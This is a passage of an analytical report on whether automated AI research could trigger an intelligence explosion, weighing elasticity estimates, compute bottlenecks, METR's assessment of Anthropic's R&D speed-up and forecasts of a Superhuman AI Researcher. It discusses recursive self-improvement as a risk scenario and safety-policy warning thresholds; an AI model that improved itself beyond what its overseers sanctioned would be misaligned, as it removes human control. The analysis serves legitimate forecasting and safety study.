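The best estimate for research comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which found an elasticity below 1 in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a typical value of about 0.5. But Jones notes that the study compared the contributions of different people, not those of machines. It shows that a brilliant colleague only partly makes up for a weak one, which doesn't tell us how well a million cheap experiments make up for a weak choice of question.

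Charles Jones and Tonetti base their estimate of 0.3 mainly on studies of how easily machines replace workers across whole industries, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those values as upper limits because part of the flexibility the studies measure comes from firms automating new tasks rather than substituting between tasks. They also point out that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% to 3.0% after 2000, although computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern, because the price of an input that becomes plentiful would then fall faster than its quantity grows.

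*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the one study that used data from AI companies, measured how well computing power replaces researchers, rather than how research tasks limit each other. It estimated an elasticity of 2.58 with one set of assumptions, which implies easy substitution, and −0.10 with another. The formula doesn't allow negative values, so the second estimate is best read as roughly zero, which implies almost no substitution. Because the same data can support both results, they are too thin to show much about the tasks within research.

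Given the evidence, the value is more likely than not to be below 1, and 0.5 is a reasonable guess for a company that hasn't reorganised its work. The value may be higher for research on small, cheap experiments, where researchers can try many ideas instead of choosing carefully, and lower for decisions about a large training run. It may also rise as teams learn to work with agents.

An AI company could measure how much human and automated research steps limit each other. Benjamin Jones proposes experiments that vary how much effort goes into each task and record the effect on the final result. He suggests starting from benchmarks such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. A company could give some randomly chosen teams ten times their usual budget for coding agents, give others more time from senior researchers, and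 compare how many lasting improvements each group finds. The trial would have to last several months, because teams given more agents would need time to change how they work.

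## Whether computing power for experiments limits automated research

Even an AI that did every research task perfectly would have to wait for its experiments, which take chips and time. Experiments already use most of the computing power in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. Running the AI researchers themselves takes additional computing power, which can come from the same chips.

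A company could therefore have a Superhuman AI Researcher and gain little from it. The milestone compares AI researchers with human ones, and a shortage of chips would hold back both. Suppose other office work is 20 months behind AI research at today's pace. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, AI would close that gap in two months. If a shortage of chips limited the speedup to 1.5 times, closing the gap would take over 13 months, and two-thirds of the progress in that time would have happened anyway. AI research would still have come first, but with little effect on how soon other office work followed.

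### A figure from manufacturing

Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit automated research early. They consider a company with a fixed stock of chips, whose AI researchers make AI software more efficient. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Erdil and Barnett think this loop would be about as likely as not to keep accelerating if research needed only researchers' effort, but they think research also needs data from experiments. Among the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year.

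That coincidence suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how far researchers could do without them. Erdil and Barnett had no estimate for AI, so they used one from US manufacturing, where Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval in 2014 put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. At that value, Erdil and Barnett write, an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

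The constant-elasticity formula from the previous section shows roughly why, with researchers' effort and experiment compute as the two inputs. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, ten times as many researchers on the same chips do only 2.4 times as much research, and unlimited researchers do only five times as much. The acceleration ends well before that limit, because each doubling of the researchers adds less while new ideas get harder to find.

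However, the ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. The table shows the most research that unlimited researchers could do on the same chips, as a multiple of the previous amount.

| Weight of researchers' effort | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.5 | 2.6 | 38 |
| One-half | 2 | 5 | 512 |
| Two-thirds | 3 | 13 | about 20,000 |

There is no ceiling if the elasticity is 1, so a figure borrowed from manufacturing would have to be very nearly right to be useful, and there is little reason to think that this one is. A researcher can sometimes skip an experiment by working out the answer from an earlier one, but a machine operator still needs the machine. Factories also don't multiply their workforce a thousandfold while keeping the same machines, so manufacturing data can't show what would happen if an AI company did.

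Erdil and Barnett accept that the elasticity in AI research could be 1 or more, but they still think it best to treat a software-only explosion as unlikely until better data appear. The manufacturing figure is a reason to expect some limit, since inputs in other industries commonly depend on one another. But it is almost no help in judging whether the limit is a doubling or a thousandfold increase.

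### Opposite answers from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, uses AI companies' own spending to estimate how easily chips can replace researchers, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company should buy many more chips per researcher if chips can easily replace researchers, but keep the ratio about the same if it needs the two in fixed proportions. The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

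Whitfill and Wu got their high estimate, 2.58, by counting raw computing power. They got their low estimate, −0.10, by counting how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A hypothetical company shows how the same purchases can produce both a high and a low estimate. Over several years, computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and the company buys 100 times as much of it per researcher. A tenfold fall in price has led to a hundredfold rise in quantity, which implies an elasticity of 2. But training the company's largest model now also takes 100 times as much computing. The company can therefore run only as many full-size experiments per researcher as before, and each one costs ten times as much relative to wages. Because the number of experiments per researcher didn't fall when their price rose, the elasticity measured this way is zero.

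These calculations have different implications for whether a software-only explosion could happen. With an elasticity of 2.58, one is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. With an elasticity near zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments. An explosion would then require each advance to make the next one so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could have set it off. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

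Both estimates are uncertain because Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe experiment compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, at every company and in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues for the same company and year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method uses only changes. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one based on large experiments could be "badly wrong".

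They report that their other checks gave qualitatively similar results. But in one of those checks, when they calculated the price of computing differently, the estimate based on raw computing power fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Because that is below 1, even this estimate would imply a ceiling on research.

The version with large experiments has limited statistical support. Accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if only raw computing power mattered. But computing got cheaper and training runs got larger over the same years, and 27 observations are too few to separate the two effects well. All the data also come from before AI did much of the research.

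Deciding between them requires knowing whether the smallest experiment that gives a trustworthy answer has to grow along with the largest models. A company could check this in its own records by finding the smallest run that would have predicted the success of the methods it adopted each year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

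### How much room the 2026 models leave

Several papers from 2026 model whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Much depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. If AI does all the research and nothing else is scarce, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, because each improvement adds more than enough AI labour to produce the next.

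In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review estimates of *r* from earlier work on three areas of AI research. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, though the uncertainty ranges for two of the three areas extend below 1. Using the averages, they calculate that software quality would first double 4.5 months after full automation, and that each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

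This calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data. It also assumes that doubling the number of researchers working at once makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Models of this kind usually assume less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the speed of progress and *r* stayed the same, the 17 months would become about 23. A shortage of chips could have a much larger effect than this modest change.

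With scarce experiments, the condition for acceleration becomes

*r* × *w* > 1,

where *w* is the percentage by which research output rises when researchers' effort rises by 1% and the chips stay the same. The averages that Chan and colleagues use give an *r* of about 1.4, so *w* has to be above roughly 0.72. If the elasticity between researchers and experiments is below 1, *w* also falls as the researchers multiply, and an acceleration that has begun will eventually stop. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They conclude that the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow, and that nobody knows whether they do.

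Tadepalli's model of capability and efficiency has a return for efficiency of only 1.07, so a much smaller role for experiment compute would be enough to stop the acceleration. By the same reasoning, *w* would have to be above 0.93, so the acceleration would fail if experiment compute accounted for even a tenth of research output. The model leaves out experiment compute, so its result that progress accelerates without end in about half of the simulations applies only if experiments are not scarce.

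Even without that problem, the result depends heavily on how fast AI becomes more efficient, and estimates in Tadepalli's sources range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Cunningham and colleagues combine experiment compute, human researchers and AI researchers into a single quantity, research effort, and ask how much a better model has to raise that effort for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They measure models by Epoch AI's capabilities index. They set *r* at 1 because historical growth rates suggest that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They calculate from the relation between training compute and index scores that each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by 15%.

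For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point. Even this is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high.

The need for computing power to run experiments probably makes the shortfall larger. A fourfold gain in researchers' productivity raises research effort less than fourfold, because it doesn't give them more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If researchers' effort has a weight of one-third and the elasticity is 1, a fourfold gain in productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

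These figures describe the past two years, and the gain per point seems to be rising. Cunningham and Whitfill, who both worked on the paper, discuss it in a note for METR (2026) and list shortages of data, training compute, experiments and computing power for AI researchers among the things that could make an acceleration fade. They don't think the evidence for any of these is overwhelming, and they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

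### The time each generation takes

Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can now last three months or more, a delay that remains even with plenty of chips. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) analyzes how this delay affects an intelligence explosion. The usual models treat improvement as continuous, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord instead models improvement as a series of rounds, with AI building a better AI in each one, and calls the length of a round the generation time.

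If the first round of AI improvement took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. But if rounds have a minimum length, only a limited number fit into any period, so progress can't become infinite by any date, however much each round adds. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting the software around itself, take only seconds, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

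He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as the rounds get shorter, then settle at a constant, much faster rate before levelling off. For example, if each round makes AI 50% better on some measure, and rounds shrink from six months to one month, AI would improve about 130-fold in a year instead of a little over twofold. A minimum generation time therefore rules out the most extreme forecasts, but it wouldn't by itself leave other fields much time to catch up.

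Ord's model doesn't show how short the rounds could become. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could keep improving one AI model through post-training instead of starting again, or train more efficiently so that each run is shorter. They say it is unclear how much either would help.

### Ways round a shortage of chips

People who doubt that computing power will be a serious limit often point to small experiments. If a company can predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size, it can test a thousand times as many ideas with the same computing power. Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. showed that such predictions are sometimes possible. But to sustain an acceleration, AI would have to keep getting better at them, because a fixed reduction in the size of experiments raises the limit on research speed only once.

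There is also strong evidence that small tests miss important things. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach's team could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and that all but about 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The transformer, for instance, helps large models a great deal but small ones relatively little, so a company that tested it only on small models might have passed it over. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different methods.

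AI could also choose experiments better and waste fewer of them. Tests that Anthropic reported give this some direct support. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, while models released in 2025 had done so 50% of the time. But the gain is limited, because better choices can only save the experiments that would have failed. If one experiment in five now leads to an improvement, perfect foresight would make the same chips five times as productive, a very large gain for a company. Any further gain would require ideas better than today's successes.

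More efficient training removes the shortage of computing power only where small experiments are good enough. It looks like the most solid reply to concerns about the shortage, because nobody disputes that training now needs less computing power. If it needs a third as much, the same chips can run three times as many experiments of the old size. But the company will also use the saving to train a more powerful main model. If its experiments have to keep pace with that model, it can run no more of them than before, as Whitfill and Wu point out in a footnote.

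Companies can also get more chips. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so any limit that raw computing power sets on research would rise at about the same rate. But progress would then depend on factories and power supplies, which AI can't speed up as quickly as software. An AI that was superhuman only at AI research would be of limited help with these.

For today's agents, a shortage of chips may not be the main problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test of agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, which covered both the agents and their experiments. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham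 and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. More chips would not have helped these agents much, because they needed better ideas. A company whose AI had better ideas would be more likely to run short of chips to test them.

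## What the measured speed-up inside AI companies shows

Whatever holds AI research back, whether chips, ideas or judgement, also limits how fast a company's models improve, so it makes sense to measure that speed directly. METR did so at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the extra speed came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research. But readers have to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

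### A faster-rising index

METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic and put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

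The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 between the two rates means, for example, that scores that used to rise by 10 points a year now rise by 19.

| Estimate | Speed since October 2025 (earlier speed = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
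| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the wider range comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.9 is probably the better guide. Most of the team settled on about 2 but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

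*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that including the newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It adds that these models make it hard to maintain that Anthropic's models made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then went on improving at the old rate, which one could still argue from the public models alone.

Even a lasting acceleration might not come from AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. People had found a better way to train models. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the new acceleration comes on top of most of the 2024 one, but it could have a similar cause.

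### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out one other cause, faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and staff there disagreed about how much was due to AI. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

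From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. If the causes of the speed-up add together, AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, which raises the speed from 1 to about 1.7. If they multiply, the result is 1.9<sup>0.8</sup>, which is also about 1.7. The estimate of the total speed-up matters much more. Using addition, the same 80% gives 1.3 if the total is 1.4, and 2.6 if it is 3.

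The calculation also combines an average over a year with a guess about the end of that year. If the speed stayed at 1.9 throughout while AI's share of the speed-up grew, the other causes must have contributed less and less. For example, a new training method could have given a boost in late 2025 that ran out by the summer. But it would be a coincidence if that decline closely matched the growth in AI's contribution, and the public data are too rough to show whether it did.

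Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, saying it was removing confidential details that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say where a redaction mattered. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

Anthropic's estimates were a little lower. Its public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. These figures matter because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold.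 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR's finding applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. This is a serious limit, because good scores on such tasks don't always mean useful work. METR's *Notes* include a test from March 2026 in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic checks. Progress in judgement, such as designing a good evaluation, is much harder to measure. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast at gradable tasks and only slightly faster at everything else.

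### Why doubling a company's progress takes more than doubling its workers' output

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling a company's rate of progress is a far bigger gain than doubling how much each employee gets done. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each of these makes a company's models four times as good in a normal year, for a total gain of 16-fold. Progress at twice the speed means two 16-fold gains in a year, or 256-fold. If computing power still provides only a factor of four, better methods have to provide a factor of 64, which would normally take three years. Researchers therefore have to improve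 methods three times as fast for the company to progress twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need chips to test their methods. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, research output grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the speed of the search then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so they need more and more help from AI to maintain the new speed. Cotra thinks Anthropic's researchers may by now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI.

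This means working ten times as fast, which is better than having ten times as many researchers, because ten researchers can't do in a day what one could do in ten days if each step depends on the one before. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring more people, however many it hired.

If these estimates are roughly right, they rule out the most pessimistic views about how much chips limit research. If researchers and chips have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited researchers could only double the research done on a given stock of chips. Cotra's figures imply that Anthropic may already have passed that point. The estimates don't rule out a ceiling at five or ten times the old speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year,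 but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

### What eight times as much code implies

The company figures that people quote most often measure only parts of the work. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. It added that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

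In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculates what an eightfold rise would mean for researchers. Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, their total output rises by 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.8 times. Surprisingly, the result hardly changes at other elasticities.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | How many times as fast coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
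|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If researchers need both coding and other work to make progress, they will shift most of their time from coding to the rest of their research once coding gets fast. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster. If coding and other work can easily replace each other, researchers will code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up would be enough to produce the same amount of code.

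The table also provides evidence about how strongly research tasks limit one another. Kwa finds it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding, or that AI makes them 114 times as fast at it, and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. That would rule out the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the economy as a whole.

That conclusion depends on the new code being as good as the old. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, the ten whose work METR could compare with and without AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (between 1.2 and 2.6 times). If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the eightfold rise is really about 4.4-fold. By Kwa's formula, an elasticity of 0.3 then requires coding to be only about 20 times as fast, with researchers spending 11% of their time on it. That doesn't seem impossible,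 so strong complementarity can't be ruled out.

People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Such code has some value, but much less per line than code people would have written anyway. Even so, Kwa thinks coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, and considers 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

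The gain is smaller for the company as a whole. Kwa uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the speed of R&D rises with labour to the power 0.55. Making researchers 2.8 times as productive would then make R&D about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of R&D would require making them 3.5 times as productive. If the 1.8-fold speed-up applies only to the search for better methods, and methods account for half of all progress, the company's models would have been improving about 1.4 times as fast in the spring of 2026. This is well below METR's figure for the autumn. The difference could come from improvements in models since the spring, from AI's help with work other than coding, or from causes unrelated to AI.

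### What the staff report

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That is close to the tenfold gain Cotra derives from METR's result, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR said the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had come in since. It also objected that AI could greatly speed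 up research before automating all of it, a possibility that Anthropic's argument left out.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. That result is now out of date. By February 2026, METR (2026) had found that a newer randomised trial was likely to understate the gain, because some developers withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most, to avoid having to do them without it.

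Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. That share is only weak evidence of how much faster the work is going. If people do as much as before and their work is now 74% of the total, output is 1 / 0.74, or 1.35 times what it was. A tenfold gain would therefore have to come mainly from AI's help with the 74% that Claude doesn't lead. This is possible, because a person can lead a project in which agents write all the code and run every experiment. So most of the speed-up, if it is real, comes from people and AI working together, not from AI that could replace the people.

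METR's account of the research supports that reading. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though staff described "signs of life". One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. In April 2026 Anthropic likewise described the acceleration as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. This evidence fits Lambert's picture of humans directing the research at least as well as the view that a Superhuman AI Researcher is near.

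OpenAI's heavy spending on coding agents is no better as a measure of speed, because it shows what the company pays for them, not how much research it gets in return.

### Use outside the AI companies

AI use and its effects are much more limited in the rest of the economy. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

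The figures for businesses count how many firms use AI at all, or notice any effect on profit, while METR measured how fast one company's product improves. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that AI is better at AI research than at other work. In the usage figures, a firm that uses AI for a few emails counts the same as one that has rebuilt its claims department around it. Use also varies widely by industry, with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms using AI, even though every firm can buy the same models.

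AI companies also have several advantages that don't depend on how well suited their work is to AI. Their staff get new models before anyone else, and some models never leave the company. The companies can also run models on a scale no ordinary customer could afford. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference in computing power at about 10,000-fold. An insurer with the same models, the same budget and equally experienced staff might see a large speed-up too.

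Demand for the work also differs. An AI company can always use more research, but an insurer receives only as many claims as its customers make, so an AI that handled claims ten times as fast would not make the insurer grow ten times as fast. It would lower the insurer's costs, but only once the insurer had reorganised its staff.

Even so, spending on AI is growing quickly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Customers outside these companies are evidently finding more uses for AI, though we can't tell from revenue how many of them are programmers.

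Slower adoption probably explains most of the contrast for office work made up of text and forms, because in tests AI is about as good at this work as it is at AI research, or months behind. For design, video and physical work, AI's lack of ability explains much more of the contrast.

### Discoveries that anyone can count

Public discoveries are another test, since outsiders can count them and people in many fields now use AI to look for them. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared rates of discovery before and after January 2026 in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

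Security showed by far the clearest change. The last column below converts the 2026 counts to a full year.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

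AI is explicitly credited in only about 1% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 42% of cURL's. The more severe categories grew less, as did the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. But the overall rise is too sharp and widespread to be a coincidence.

METR thought that research in mathematics had probably accelerated, but found this hard to measure. Submissions of new papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, and AI helped to solve three problems from well-known lists. Those figures date from before the Navier–Stokes result, and the case for an acceleration is much stronger now. Academic science in general had changed less. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on the preprint server arXiv did not seem to contain more results than before, and that the number of papers had grown fastest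 in AI.

METR's third group was seven long-running efforts to improve an algorithm, none of which clearly accelerated. The chess program Stockfish, for example, was still gaining about 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013. Two of the seven, the NanoGPT competition and a similar CIFAR-10 competition for training an image classifier, are small-scale versions of AI research. AI set some of the records in both. It cut the best time in the CIFAR-10 competition by 23%, a good result but not unusual compared with earlier records.

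These results fit poorly with the idea that AI is especially suited to AI research. Finding vulnerabilities is skilled computer work, and in public data AI has sped it up more than it has sped up the training of small models. The speed-up also exceeds METR's estimate for Anthropic, although a count of bugs and a capability score are hardly comparable. The case also shows that people outside the AI companies adopt AI within months when it is good at their work, the results are easy to check and somebody pays for it. Slow adoption therefore doesn't fully explain the small effects elsewhere.

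METR suggests several reasons for the differences between fields. People may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities, AI may find some kinds of problem harder than others, and the data may be better in some fields. AI companies may also be keeping their discoveries about algorithms secret, which would explain how progress could be speeding up at Anthropic but not in the public competitions. Contestants who rely on public models may also get less help with AI research than Anthropic's own researchers, who use different models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it limited the model's help with developing leading language models.

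## How soon other work would follow

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward by a year or more. Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could do all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

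These forecasts put the two milestones only months apart. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a SAR in 2027, and it is equally likely to arrive in any month. TED-AI would have to follow about two months after the SAR to have a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, or about seven months after to have a 35% chance. An insurer would then have less than a year between hearing about the SAR and AI being able to do nearly all its office work.

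### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The group used several simple methods that extend a recent trend until it reaches the level of a SAR.

| What the method extends | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| The recent pace of AI progress, until AI has the research taste of the best people | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing boost to research from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
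| How much more productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The research-taste method gives September or July, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its settings. The index method gives December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no real help a year ago and all the speed-up has come since. The group also cites a small model by Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions. The model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating, which would also put a SAR in 2027.

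Most of these methods leave out any further speed-up as AI takes over more of the research, so their dates may be too late. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the date based on their reports too early. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several depend on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or its index scores overstate its progress, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

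The group's main model, the AI Futures Model, gives an earlier date. The forecasters ran it many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the figure they infer from METR's assessment. The median date for a SAR in those runs is February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth was slower in the runs that matched both figures.

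In the median run that matched the November figure, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. There is some evidence for this. In the AI Futures Project's August update, its forecaster Brendan Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But the agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval showed poor judgement when they had to carry out a whole project. If AI's taste in real projects is still below a typical researcher's, the February date is too early.

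### From a SAR to TED-AI

In the AI Futures Model, AI first automates coding, then research taste, and finally improves itself without people. In this last stage, AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, which makes the software more efficient and gives the next AI even better taste. Good ideas also get harder to find, but progress accelerates if taste improves fast enough to outweigh that.

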